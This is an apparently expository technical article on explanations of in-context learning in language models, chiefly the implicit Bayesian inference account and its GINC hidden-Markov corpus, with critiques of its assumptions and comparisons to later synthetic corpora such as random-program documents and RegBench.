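If the starting property is 5 and the first entity is 3, the cell for that pair gives the token "l". The entity stays the same and the property moves to 4, which gives "aw". One more step gives the output, and a backslash ends the example. The final example omits its output, which the model has to predict. The correct answer is the most probable next token under the prompt's concept, so a perfect score is possible. Xie and colleagues used examples of 3, 5, 8 and 10 tokens, with 0 to 64 examples per prompt and 2,500 prompts for each combination.

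Like the list of names and nationalities, such a prompt is improbable under the pretraining distribution. The entity stays the same across a backslash at least 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) in a document, but only 10% of the time from one example to the next in a prompt. Each example also starts from the same property, even if the concept rarely moves there from a delimiter, and the backslash comes after exactly k tokens, whether or not the concept was likely to produce one.

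The true concept can still be inferred from an improbable prompt, because inference compares the prompt's probability under different concepts. All five concepts share the entity table, so an unlikely change of entity lowers that probability by about the same factor under each and has little effect on the comparison. Property jumps do affect it, because their probabilities differ between concepts. If the transition from the delimiter to the starting property has probability 0.05 under the true concept and 0.20 under another concept, each boundary between examples multiplies the odds in favour of the other concept by four.

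### The prediction as an average over concepts

A predictor that knew the generator but not the concept would average over the concepts. Writing θ for a concept and y for the next token,

p(y | prompt) = Σ_θ p(y | prompt, θ) · p(θ | prompt)

The second factor is the posterior, the probability of each concept given the prompt. Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the prior p(θ) times the probability of the prompt under θ. Dividing by the probability of the prompt under the true concept, θ*, leaves the proportions unchanged, so each concept counts in proportion to

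p(θ) · exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) · log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

and n is the number of examples. For the true concept the exponential is always 1. If rₙ settles at a negative value for a rival, the rival's influence shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and the average comes to consist almost entirely of the true concept's prediction.

Xie and colleagues call this inference implicit because nobody trains the model to identify concepts. But a model that matches the pretraining distribution exactly must produce these averaged probabilities, however it computes them. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) starts from the same mixture of HMMs but describes the prediction as a kernel regression.

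The remaining step is to show that rₙ becomes negative. Standard results on Bayesian inference assume independent observations from the model's own distribution, and prompts break both assumptions. Under the pretraining distribution, the hidden state at each delimiter links one example to the next. Xie and colleagues use the delimiters to separate the examples approximately, which introduces a bounded error for each one. The sign of rₙ then depends on whether the evidence inside each example outweighs the errors at its boundaries.

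The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the evidence. For the token at position j, KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) is the average logarithm of the probability the prompt distribution gives that token divided by the probability θ gives it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The true concept is distinguishable if, for every other concept θ,

KL₁(θ*‖θ) + KL₂(θ*‖θ) + … + KLₖ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

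The first error term is log(1/c₈), where c₈ is a lower bound on the probability of any hidden state at the start of a document. The second is 2·log(c₂/c₁) + log(c₄/c₃), where c₁ is a lower bound on the probability of moving to a delimiter state under the true concept, and c₂ is an upper bound on that probability under the other concepts. The constants c₃ and c₄ are lower and upper bounds on the probability that a document starts in a delimiter state. The second term is small when delimiters are about equally likely everywhere.

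By Theorem 1, if this condition and the paper's other assumptions hold, the model's most probable answer converges to the correct one as the number of examples grows. Its error rate then reaches the lowest value any predictor could achieve.

### A case with two concepts

Suppose there are only two concepts, A and B, with equal priors, and A generated the prompt. Each example provides 1.2 nats of evidence for A on average, but each boundary between examples provides 0.5 nats of evidence for B, because it is about 1.65 times as probable under B as under A. The net gain for A is 0.7 nats per example, so the odds for A after n examples are e^(0.7n) to 1. Suppose also that A gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.1. The last column shows what happens if the examples are shorter and provide only 0.4 nats each.

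| Examples | Odds for A | Posterior for A | Probability of the right answer | Odds for A with short examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.45 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 67% | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 80% | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 33 | 97% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1,097 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 0.37 |

Five of the longer examples are enough for odds of about 33 to 1. The short examples fail the condition because 0.4 is less than 0.5, so each additional one moves the odds slightly towards the wrong concept. If every token carries 0.2 nats, an example needs at least three tokens to meet the condition.

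The short-example column assumes that the boundary adds the full 0.5 nats of error. The theorem's error terms are upper limits, and the proof only bounds rₙ from above. The condition is therefore sufficient for in-context learning but not necessary, so a prompt that fails it can still lead to the right concept.

The same calculation may explain why random labels often do little harm. Suppose 0.9 of the 1.2 nats come from the inputs and 0.3 from the output. If randomising the outputs only removed those 0.3 nats, the net gain would fall to 0.4 nats per example, and five examples would still give odds of about 7 to 1. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab makes this argument without the numbers and connects it to further experiments by Min and colleagues. Replacing the input sentences with random sentences from a news corpus, or the labels with random English words, lowered accuracy by up to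 16 points. These results fit the Bayesian account, but they would also fit a model that only needs familiar-looking inputs and labels to respond sensibly.

### When concepts are too similar

If a rival fails the condition, the evidence against it is smaller than the error terms. Its predictions are therefore close to the true concept's, and confusing the two causes limited prediction error. Let ε be the largest total error term among such rivals. Their divergence from the true concept is at most ε over the whole example, so the average over the k − 1 tokens after the first is at most ε/(k − 1).

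Theorem 3 uses this to bound the error for test inputs of random length. Theorem 2 covers test inputs of the full length, but it requires predictions to vary smoothly with the concept, and its bound is looser when predictions vary much faster in some directions than in others. Xie and colleagues conclude from both theorems that error above the lowest possible rate falls roughly as 1/k.

That rate looks optimistic. It assumes that the function converting divergence into error is linear, but for small values the function behaves like a square root. If the divergence bound falls from 0.1 to 0.025 nats, for example, the error bound falls only from 0.44 to 0.22. The theorems therefore guarantee a rate closer to 1/√k for long examples. Under either rate, longer examples should help even when they contain no additional input-output pairs.

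Xie and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 with short LAMBADA passages. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples and 70.7% with five examples about twice as long. Repeating the five short examples to match the longer prompt's length gave 69.6%, and using ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The longer examples did better, as predicted, but a difference of 0.9 points, reported without an error bar, is weak support.

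### GINC does not meet the theorem's conditions

The theorem inspired GINC's design, but the corpus as built does not meet its conditions. GINC has 100 hidden states, so c₈ is at most 1/100 and ε_start is at least 4.6 nats. From any entity, the least likely change has a probability of at most 0.011, while staying has a probability of at least 0.9, so c₂/c₁ is at least 81 and the delimiter term, ε_delim, is at least 8.8 nats. The total is at least 13.4 nats per example. A three-token example would have to favour the true concept by a factor of about 87 per token, which is implausible for tables of this kind, and even a ten-token example would need a factor of nearly 4.

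The prompts also break another assumption. Theorem 1 requires the states that open each example to resemble those that normally follow a delimiter. The total variation distance between the two, which ranges from 0 to 1, can be at most a quarter of the probability gap between the best and second-best answers, so it cannot exceed 0.25. In GINC the distance is at least 0.8, because documents usually keep the same entity after a delimiter, while prompts draw a new one. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may not satisfy this assumption but say the simpler procedure worked in practice.

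So the theorem does not guarantee in-context learning on GINC, although Xie and colleagues observed it there. Both can be true because the theorem gives only sufficient conditions, and its bounds count the entity jumps in full even though the jumps mostly cancel. The more general argument, that examples can outweigh misleading boundaries, explains GINC better than the theorem's exact inequality does.

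### Does a trained model match the distribution?

The derivation uses p for both the corpus and the model, which assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly. *What and How Does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang et al.) later relaxes this assumption and shows that the average in-context error is the sum of the pretraining error and a term that falls as 1/T, where T is the length of the prompt. An imperfect model can therefore still come close to the Bayesian prediction on average.

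Small transformers can also come close to ideal Bayesian prediction in practice. Ray, Riechers and Shai trained transformers on a mixture of two three-state HMMs in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*. An ideal predictor for this mixture has to track both which HMM is active and which state it is in. A linear map from the trained network's activations estimated the exact probabilities for both with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the gap between a transformer's predictions and the Bayesian ones generally shrank with more pretraining prompts and longer contexts, though that transformer was trained on prompts rather than documents.

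Ray and colleagues tested their network on sequences from the mixture it had trained on, which lack the jumps found in a few-shot prompt. The working note *A Research Question* identifies this as an open problem, since a model that matches exact Bayesian inference on familiar data may not do so on prompts unlike its training data. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) similarly warns that good average loss does not establish Bayesian behaviour. This seems the most serious weakness of the exact-fit assumption. Training loss depends mostly on ordinary documents, so a model could be badly wrong about rare sequences with almost no effect on its loss, and the theory describes few-shot prompts as rare sequences.

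Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested real language models on very simple data, such as a series of 50 biased coin flips. If the order of the flips doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor has the martingale property, which means that generating some of the missing flips should not change its later predictions on average, because its own guesses contain no new information. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and versions of GPT-3 mostly passed when they generated 25 flips, while GPT-4 failed in two of the three settings. Failures were more frequent with 100 flips. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

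Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their tests are strong evidence against exact Bayesian inference over independent observations. They are less decisive about the HMM account, because its pretraining distribution links neighbouring examples, so even a perfect predictor need not treat them as interchangeable. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) also accepts that transformers violate the martingale property, but argues that they reach optimal performance by information-theoretic measures. It therefore remains plausible that language models approximate Bayesian prediction, but not that they match it exactly.

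### Was the prompt's concept in the pretraining data?

Theorem 1 also assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the family that generated the pretraining documents. GINC meets this assumption by construction. The more recent *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) keeps a version of it. The paper proves that the posterior concentrates on the true task at a rate that depends on the pretraining distribution, but only if that distribution gives the task some probability.

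A concept with a very small probability in pretraining could still be inferred given enough examples, but it would take many. A concept that accounts for a millionth of pretraining starts 13.8 nats behind one that accounts for nearly all the rest. If each example favors the rarer concept by 0.7 nats, the two would become equally probable after about 20 examples. Real models often improve after one to five examples, which in this account means the task was common in pretraining or each example was highly informative.

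The assumption is plausible for a prompt about nationalities, since many documents link names with nationalities, but doubtful for new mappings. The Stanford AI Lab post describes an experiment by Rong in which a language model learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, a rule that ordinary documents are unlikely to follow. The post suggests that a concept could consist of several hidden variables, such as one for syntax and another for meaning, which a model could combine in ways it had never seen. General operations such as copying or swapping labels might then produce the sports-to-animals rule.

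This reply would extend the theory, which was originally mainly about task recognition, to some forms of task learning. It would also make the theory harder to test, because a sufficiently flexible family of concepts can account for almost any success after the fact. A larger family also contains more near neighbours of the true concept, which makes distinguishability harder to satisfy. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Bayesian account falls short specifically on compositional tasks. GINC can't settle this, because each of its concepts is a single table with no reusable parts.

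### Do delimiters carry information?

The theory allows delimiters to mislead a model a little, but assumes that no delimiter is much more likely under one concept than another. *Blink of an eye* (2025) simplifies the setting by making the transition probabilities around a delimiter independent of the concept. These probabilities then cancel when concepts are compared, so the penalty disappears. In real text, however, a "#" often marks a heading and a question mark usually ends a question, so both are evidence about the kind of document they appear in.

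*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried 30 characters as separators between otherwise identical examples. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with a question mark. In the Llama family, the gap on a test of common-sense questions grew from 29.1 points at 8 billion parameters to 40 at 70 billion.

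A large effect from a bad delimiter can be explained in the theory as a large error term. But if the distinguishability condition holds for two delimiters, the model's answers with each should converge as the number of examples grows. Su and colleagues found that models remained sensitive to the delimiter when given more examples. Either the condition failed for some of the delimiters, or the models were not making the inference the theory describes.

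All of these models were instruction-tuned, which may explain part of the sensitivity. Still, the assumption that delimiters are uninformative seems the least realistic of the three for language in general. Newlines were among the best delimiters in the experiments, so the assumption is probably least harmful for prompts that put each example on its own line.

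## What did models trained on the hidden Markov corpus get right and wrong?

As in real few-shot prompting, models trained on GINC improve with more examples, their accuracy depends on the order of the examples, and in some settings they do better with no examples than with a few. They differ from large language models in two ways: an older type of network outperforms the transformers, and they fail on concepts missing from their training documents.

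Xie and colleagues trained transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, and LSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one token at a time and stores information from it in a fixed-size memory. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

### More examples and longer examples

For both types of network, accuracy rose with the number and length of examples. This rise is weak evidence by itself, but Xie and colleagues also tested which changes to the corpus would make it disappear, using the 4-layer transformer and a vocabulary of 50.

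When models were trained on documents from only one concept, their accuracy did not improve with more examples. The paper calls this a failure of in-context learning, but a perfect model should show the same result, because with only one concept the examples give no new information about which concept applies. Models trained on random transitions saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens and still didn't learn from examples, so varied token pairs are not enough. But a corpus of random transitions contains no concept to learn, so this test removes the concepts themselves as well as the mixture. A sharper test would keep all five concepts but switch between them at random within each document, which would show whether a document has to stick to one concept.

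Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated much of this in *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction*, using a 4-layer transformer and 10 to 30 concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of documents per concept, document length and prompt length. Random transitions again prevented in-context learning. They varied the prompt's total length, from 48 to 160 tokens, so their results don't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of each example's length.

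Both groups also found higher accuracy with larger vocabularies, even though the model then has more tokens to choose from. Gong and colleagues attribute this to more diverse training data. Xie and colleagues attribute it more specifically to the hidden state being easier to infer. Leaving out the delimiters, about one in six cells of the memory matrix holds a token found in no other cell when the vocabulary has 50 tokens, compared with about two in five for 100 tokens and just over half for 150. A wrong answer on GINC can therefore mean that the model inferred the wrong concept, or that it inferred the right concept but the wrong current state.

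### The effect of example order

To test the effect of example order, Xie and colleagues drew ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each, again with the 4-layer transformer and a vocabulary of 50 tokens. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. Early reports on GPT-3 also described differences of tens of points.

The gap of 10 to 40 points is larger than the more recent measurements. If accuracies across the 24 orders are roughly normal, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6 to 10 points, compared with the average of about 2 points that Li and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because their prompts had at least eight examples. The 4-layer transformer was also the least accurate model in the GINC experiments. The results on model size suggest it had probably not finished training, so some of its sensitivity to order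 may reflect general unreliability.

Another part of the effect probably comes from the corpus, and would appear even in an ideal predictor. GINC documents usually keep the same entity after a delimiter, so a model that has learned them well will tend to treat the question as being about the entity in the last example.

Suppose the question's tokens fit two entities equally well, the correct one and the one from the last example. With no examples, the odds between them are about even. With an average entity table, the chance of keeping the same entity across a delimiter is about 0.83, and of moving to one particular other entity about 0.019. After one example, the odds are therefore about 44 to 1 in favour of the wrong entity. Changing which example comes last changes which wrong entity the model favours. This is a kind of recency bias, but toward the last example's subject rather than its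 label.

### When no examples are better than a few

The same bias should make examples harmful when the question is too short to identify its entity. *Schema-learning* results on GINC fit this prediction. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023) trained a clone-structured causal graph, which is not a neural network but a type of hidden Markov model with several hidden copies, or clones, of each token. With 50 clones per token, its accuracy was:

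| Examples in the prompt | 3-token examples | 5-token examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 92.7% |
| 1 | 44.5% | 92.7% |
| 4 | 46.8% | 88.3% |
| 16 | 46.0% | 90.2% |

With 3-token examples, accuracy fell by 9 points after one example and was only 46.8% after 64. More examples can correct a wrong inference about the concept, but each one also introduces another misleading entity. With 5-token examples, the first example did not reduce accuracy, though later ones reduced it slightly. This model also scored 92.7% from the question's four tokens alone, so examples could add little. Whether accuracy on GINC rises with more examples therefore depends on the model as well as the corpus.

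In one variant, Xie and colleagues found that accuracy with a few examples started below zero-shot accuracy but could recover as the number of examples grew. This variant used 12 concepts, a vocabulary of 100 and a lower "temperature", a setting that controls how predictable the transitions are. At the usual temperature of 0.1, the largest of the 100 weights behind a property table is typically about a tenth of the total. At 0.01, it is about half or more, so one property usually follows another in a nearly fixed order.

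"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" suggests that the prompt's unnatural structure distracts the model at first. The theory gives a reason for this to be worse at low temperature, where transitions are nearly fixed. A jump between examples can then have a tiny probability under the true concept, which counts heavily against that concept. The transitions inside each example also distinguish the concepts more sharply, which would explain the recovery. Of the GINC results, this one most closely matches a pattern in real models, GPT-3's dip and recovery on LAMBADA. Unlike the LAMBADA question, the GINC question has the same form with and without examples.

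In-context learning does not require training documents that tend to keep the same entity. When Xie and colleagues trained 4-layer transformers on documents without this built-in tendency, in-context learning still generally worked, though less well with 50 tokens. This makes sense if a stable entity helps the model interpret the tokens within an example but misleads it between examples.

### Does size help when the loss is equal?

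Xie and colleagues report that larger transformers learn better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. If true, this would mean that size improves in-context learning in some way that next-token loss doesn't measure. The table gives accuracy with 95% intervals for 64 examples of 10 tokens each, and validation loss in brackets.

| Model | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
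|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2 ± 5.7 (1.50) | 67.4 ± 4.7 (1.59) | 92.8 ± 1.9 (1.45) |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2 ± 7.1 (1.33) | 84.6 ± 3.0 (1.42) | 98.4 ± 0.4 (1.28) |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7 ± 3.4 (1.33) | 88.7 ± 1.6 (1.43) | 98.1 ± 0.5 (1.28) |
| LSTM, 6 layers | 95.8 ± 1.1 (1.35) | 95.8 ± 1.5 (1.44) | 99.2 ± 1.1 (1.31) |

Only the step from 12 to 16 layers compares models with nearly equal loss. With 50 tokens, the gain is 3.5 ± 7.9 points if the two intervals are treated as independent, so it is compatible with no effect. With 150 tokens, the 16-layer model is slightly worse, though both models are close to the maximum. The best support for an effect of size comes from the corpus with 100 tokens, where the same calculation gives a gain of 4.1 ± 3.4 points. But the 16-layer model also used a different learning-rate schedule, so size was not the only difference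 between the models.

The step from 4 to 12 layers brings a much larger gain, of 21 points with 50 tokens, but the loss also falls from 1.50 to 1.33, so this is ordinary improvement in a better-trained model. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found that the smaller models had not converged when every model trained for the same number of steps. They therefore gave each model about the same amount of computation, which allowed a 4-layer transformer 20 passes over the data and a 16-layer one 5. The validation losses were then 1.333 and 1.330. Xie and colleagues had stopped their 4-layer model after 5 passes, so much of its disadvantage in loss probably came from too little training. More training might not remove its disadvantage in accuracy, since equal loss doesn't guarantee equal in-context learning.

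Xie and colleagues are probably right that loss doesn't determine in-context ability, but their evidence that size makes the difference is weak. Arora and colleagues' results illustrate the first point more clearly than the comparison of 12 and 16 layers does. Their 2-layer and 3-layer transformers had nearly the same validation loss (1.348 and 1.341), yet they found in-context learning only in models with at least three layers. Xie and colleagues' LSTMs also had slightly higher losses than their 12-layer transformers but, with vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, clearly higher in-context accuracy.

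### Why LSTMs beat transformers

With 50 tokens, the LSTM scored 95.8% and the best transformer 84.7%, although the LSTM had 28 million parameters and the transformer 115 million. With 150 tokens, the difference was within the margin of error. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the LSTMs trained for 10 passes over the data and the transformers for 5. But the extra training can't easily explain the LSTM's lead with 50 tokens, because the LSTMs' validation loss was still slightly higher than the transformers'.

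Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs do well because they resemble HMMs. An ideal predictor for GINC has to track 500 probabilities, one for each combination of 5 concepts and 100 hidden states, and it can update them after every token without looking at earlier tokens again. An LSTM works in the same way, by updating a fixed-size memory. GINC doesn't require a model to retrieve a particular item from earlier in the prompt, a task that attention makes easy for a transformer.

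Architectures rank differently on other tasks. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the GINC result with a benchmark of artificial languages on which transformers did notably better than architectures designed to use less computation on long sequences. In the paper's own experiments, Mamba, a newer network that also carries a fixed-size state, matched transformers on linear regression but struggled to retrieve the vector paired with a given key.

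This is a mismatch with language, where prompts often contain names, labels and facts that the model has to find again. It also limits what GINC can show about architecture, since a researcher who used only GINC to choose between an LSTM and a transformer would choose the LSTM. The corpus is better suited to questions about the training data, with the architecture kept fixed.

### Concepts that were not in the training documents

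Xie and colleagues also tested their 4-layer transformer on prompts from five new concepts, each with a randomly generated property table, and in-context learning failed. The clone-structured causal graph had low accuracy on new concepts too, so the failure is not specific to transformers.

One reading is that this is a defect, because a model with a general ability to learn from examples should have improved. Real language models can learn some mappings that pretraining is unlikely to have taught them, such as consistent made-up labels for animals and food. The prompts also probably held enough information to learn a new table. Sixty-four examples of 10 tokens contain 576 transitions, or about 58 from each of the ten properties on average. If the model could identify the hidden states, that would often be enough to estimate which property usually comes next.

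The other reading is that GINC correctly models task recognition, which should fail when the task is unknown. The new concepts were also less familiar to the GINC models than most new tasks are to a language model. A labelling rule invented in English still uses familiar words and operations such as sorting and copying, whereas a new GINC table shares no reusable parts with the old ones. Some real models, such as OLMo-2 1B with invented labels, also fail on new mappings.

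The second reading seems better, but it means that GINC models only half of few-shot prompting. With five concepts, a transformer can reduce its loss by memorising five tables, so training does little to favour a method for estimating new ones. In the linear-regression task, by contrast, Garg and colleagues' model generalised to new functions after training on 10,000 functions. A GINC corpus with thousands of concepts might likewise lead a model to generalise to new concepts.

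The variants so far don't settle this. Gong and colleagues used up to 30 concepts and report that more concepts improved accuracy. But they kept the number of documents per concept fixed, so tripling the concepts also tripled the training data. Their theory covers topics that are absent from pretraining, but they don't specify that the test prompts in their GINC experiments came from such topics, so their results don't contradict the failure that Xie and colleagues found.

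### What GINC leaves untested about labels

In the standard GINC test, the examples and pretraining support the same answer. No label has a meaning that competes with the prompt, so the label-flipping test has no direct counterpart. Xie and colleagues did not randomise or swap the outputs in their prompts, and neither did Gong and colleagues or Arora and colleagues in their GINC experiments.

Arora and colleagues created another kind of conflict by fine-tuning GINC models on documents from just one of the five concepts, then testing them on prompts from all five. To estimate the probability a model assigned to each concept before seeing any examples, they fitted a Bayesian formula to its performance at different numbers of examples. The estimated probability of the fine-tuned concept rose abruptly once the amount of fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. This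 somewhat resembles the flipped-label results, where larger models rely relatively more on the prompt, but here the bias concerns which concept is likely, not what a label means.

An experimenter could create a closer counterpart by exchanging two output tokens throughout the examples and checking whether the model follows the exchange. It probably wouldn't, because the memory matrix is the same under every concept. An ideal predictor would treat an exchanged token as an unlikely jump to another state, and more examples would not teach it a new meaning. The margin for the flipped answer would then stay negative regardless of the number of examples, whereas in Qwen3 base models it is near zero at the smallest size and positive at the larger ones. To reproduce the Qwen3 pattern, the training documents would need to differ in what their tokens mean as well as in the order of their properties.

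## Do richer synthetic corpora behave more like language?

GINC has only five concepts, and models trained on it fail on prompts from new concepts. Later corpora variously add operations that combine in new ways, a new generator for every sequence, word-like frequencies, and instructions. Models trained on these corpora can handle some tasks absent from training. In most cases, however, the training sequences are episodes or close to it, so the results are weaker evidence of emergence. The clearest exception is a corpus of documents produced by random programs.

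### Documents generated by random programs

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, argue that in-context learning relies on recombining operations that recur throughout ordinary text. For example, a list of countries and capitals combines the relation "capital of" with the common practice of repeating one pattern for several items. A model that has seen each of these in other texts could recognise the combination even if it had never seen such a list.

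Their corpus describes an artificial world of 30 objects and 10 functions. Each function links every object to an object, as "capital of" links a country to a city. The functions stay the same throughout the corpus, so a model can memorise them as it would memorise facts. The generator produces a document as follows:

1. It draws a random program from a grammar.
2. It runs the program, which can loop over ten random objects, look up an object that a function links to another, test a condition, and print objects.
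3. It keeps only the printed objects as the document.

Suppose a program loops over objects x, looks up f(x), and prints x once and f(x) twice. If f maps 4 to 17 and 9 to 2, the document could begin "4 17 17 9 2 2". A model that infers the program can predict every token except the first in each group of three.

The theory covers a wider class of generators, which Hahn and Goyal call compositional attribute grammars. An ordinary probabilistic grammar first draws a tree of operations. A second step turns the tree into text, and can pass one object to several branches or repeat a branch with different objects. English allows this repetition, as in "Anna ordered tea, Ben coffee and Carla juice". A context-free grammar cannot express such repetition for an arbitrary operation.

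### A limit on the number of errors

The description length of a task, D, is the number of nodes in its tree. Evaluating one function takes three nodes. The "missing link" task, which asks for the object between two others in a chain of functions, takes nine. The iteration complexity, Rₙ, is the extra cost in nodes of repeating an operation for n different objects, and a simple loop keeps it at 1. For an ideal predictor that knows the corpus distribution, Theorem 1 adds up the errors on prompts with 0, 1, … and n − 1 examples:

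expected total number of errors ≤ C · (Rₙ + D)

The constant C depends on the grammar and the average document length, but not on n or the number of objects. If Rₙ grows more slowly than n, the error rate must fall towards zero as examples accumulate.

The proof relies on a lower bound on the prompt's probability. A tree of D nodes has probability at least e^(−ρD), where ρ depends on the least likely rule in the grammar. The ideal predictor averages over all trees, so the prompt's probability can't fall below the correct tree's contribution. Whenever the predictor's top answer is wrong, it has given the right answer a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 0.69 nats to its log loss. Because the prompt's minimum probability limits the total loss, the predictor can make only a limited number of errors.

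Suppose, for illustration, that each node adds 2 nats and everything else adds a fixed 6. Function evaluation then totals 2 × (1 + 3) + 6 = 14 nats, which limits the model to at most 20 errors however long the prompt is. The missing-link task totals 26 nats, which raises the limit to 37. With these invented figures, the bound would be useless for the longest prompts that Hahn and Goyal tested, because those had only 14 examples. They acknowledge that the bound can be vacuous when there are few objects.

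The theory is more useful for predicting what makes a task hard. It implies that tasks with longer descriptions need more examples, and that adding functions to the world makes learning harder while adding objects does not. Trained transformers matched all of these predictions. Accuracy even improved on some tasks when the number of objects rose from 30 to 300.

### Four corpora with the same tests

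Hahn and Goyal trained transformers with 2 to 12 layers on four corpora of 500 million tokens each, all describing the same world. Their tests include function evaluation and composition (finding g(f(x)) from x). In the logical tasks, such as the missing link, the answer satisfies a combination of conditions. In the classification tasks, the model uses one of two arbitrary symbols to report which of two relations holds between two objects. The table gives results for the largest model, with 85 million parameters, and prompts with 14 examples.

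| Training corpus | Contents of a document | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Function lists | Pairs of x and f(x) for one function | Succeeds only at function evaluation |
| Five HMMs | Sequences from a close copy of GINC | Fails on all the tasks |
| New HMM for each document | Sequences from freshly drawn transition tables | Above chance on logical tasks, but not on classification |
| Random programs | Output of a different program each time | Near-perfect on function evaluation and other simple tasks, above chance on every group |

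Although the function lists are episodes, they produced a much narrower ability than the random programs did. Training directly on one prompt format taught the model little beyond that format. The five HMMs' failure doesn't contradict the GINC results, because these tasks are structured differently from the GINC prompts.

The corpus with a new HMM for each document did better than the one with five HMMs, which gives some support to the suggestion that GINC needs more concepts. But Hahn and Goyal also made each step much more predictable by replacing GINC's averaged transition tables with single random permutations, so either that change or the larger number of HMMs could explain the improvement.

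### New combinations of known functions

A corpus of random programs will sometimes contain a few-shot prompt by accident. Hahn and Goyal removed every document with a passage that would serve as a prompt of at least four examples for any test task. These documents made up less than 0.02% of the corpus. They trained a 21-million-parameter model on the rest, and its accuracies across tasks correlated highly with the original model's. Accidental prompts are therefore unlikely to explain in-context learning in the original model.

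They also kept two of the functions from ever appearing in the same program. Logical tasks that required both functions were nearly as easy as the others, and performance dropped significantly only on some of the most complex ones. Composing the two functions was harder. Even the largest model failed when it had to give g(f(x)) directly, but the smallest succeeded when the examples showed f(x) before the answer. Showing f(x) after the answer helped only larger models. Hahn and Goyal similarly found that text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, did better on string-manipulation tasks when the intermediate step came first.

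These models handle tasks that their training documents did not contain. But every test uses functions whose values the model could memorise during training. The model must infer from the examples how to combine these functions, but no test requires it to learn a new one. This ability lies somewhere between task recognition and task learning. The classification tasks come closest to a test with invented labels, and the models performed above chance but far from perfectly on them.

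The model predicts every token of documents that vary widely in structure, so the training is not episodic in the usual sense. However, the loops make many documents repetitive. In-context learning disappeared when Hahn and Goyal removed either the loops or the look-up step, but removing conditions had no noticeable effect. They acknowledge that their documents repeat a lot of structure internally but share no grammar or vocabulary conventions with one another, unlike real text. In-context learning does emerge in this corpus, but it may depend on more internal repetition than most prose contains.

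As in base language models, accuracy rose with the number of examples and with model size, and larger models gained most on the more complex tasks. The models also learned some tasks suddenly during training while the loss fell smoothly. The shortest prompts had two examples, so the experiments can't show whether a model ever does better without examples. They also didn't include swapped labels or measure sensitivity to the order of the examples.

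### A different generator for every sequence

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, explain how training on many tasks discourages the kind of memorisation that GINC's five concepts allow. The next-token loss on a sequence is

−log p(d₁) − log p(d₂ | d₁) − log p(d₃ | d₁, d₂) − …

This sum is also the compressed length of the sequence under prequential coding, a compression method that updates its model after each item. When each sequence has its own generator, the model can shorten the code only by learning quickly from the first items. The loss then rewards in-context learning and favours simple explanations, because these need less data.

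One testbed is a family of hidden Markov models (HMMs). The test HMMs have transition and emission tables that don't appear in training. The emission tables set the symbols that each state produces, whereas in GINC a token means the same thing under every concept. Two versions of Mamba had lower prediction error on the unseen HMMs than a standard transformer. The tests measured prediction along a continuous sequence, so they don't show how the models would handle the abrupt jumps between examples in a few-shot prompt.

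*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a different family of generators, finite automata, in a benchmark called RegBench. A finite automaton has a set of states, and each permitted symbol leads from one state to another. RegBench draws automata with 4 to 12 states and an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols. Each state permits one to four symbols, all equally likely. A training sequence consists of 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, separated by delimiters, and the test sequences come from automata that the model has not seen.

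Akyürek and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the automaton permits the symbol the model rates most likely. They also measure total variation distance, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the true ones and 1 when they don't overlap. The table shows results after training on 2,500 sequences. RetNet and GLA are networks that, like LSTMs, carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next.

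| Model | Permitted predictions | Distance from true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6% | 0.203 |
| RetNet | 80.0% | 0.392 |
| GLA | 52.6% | 0.624 |
| RetNet with n-gram heads | 94.0% | 0.217 |
| GLA with n-gram heads | 94.6% | 0.207 |

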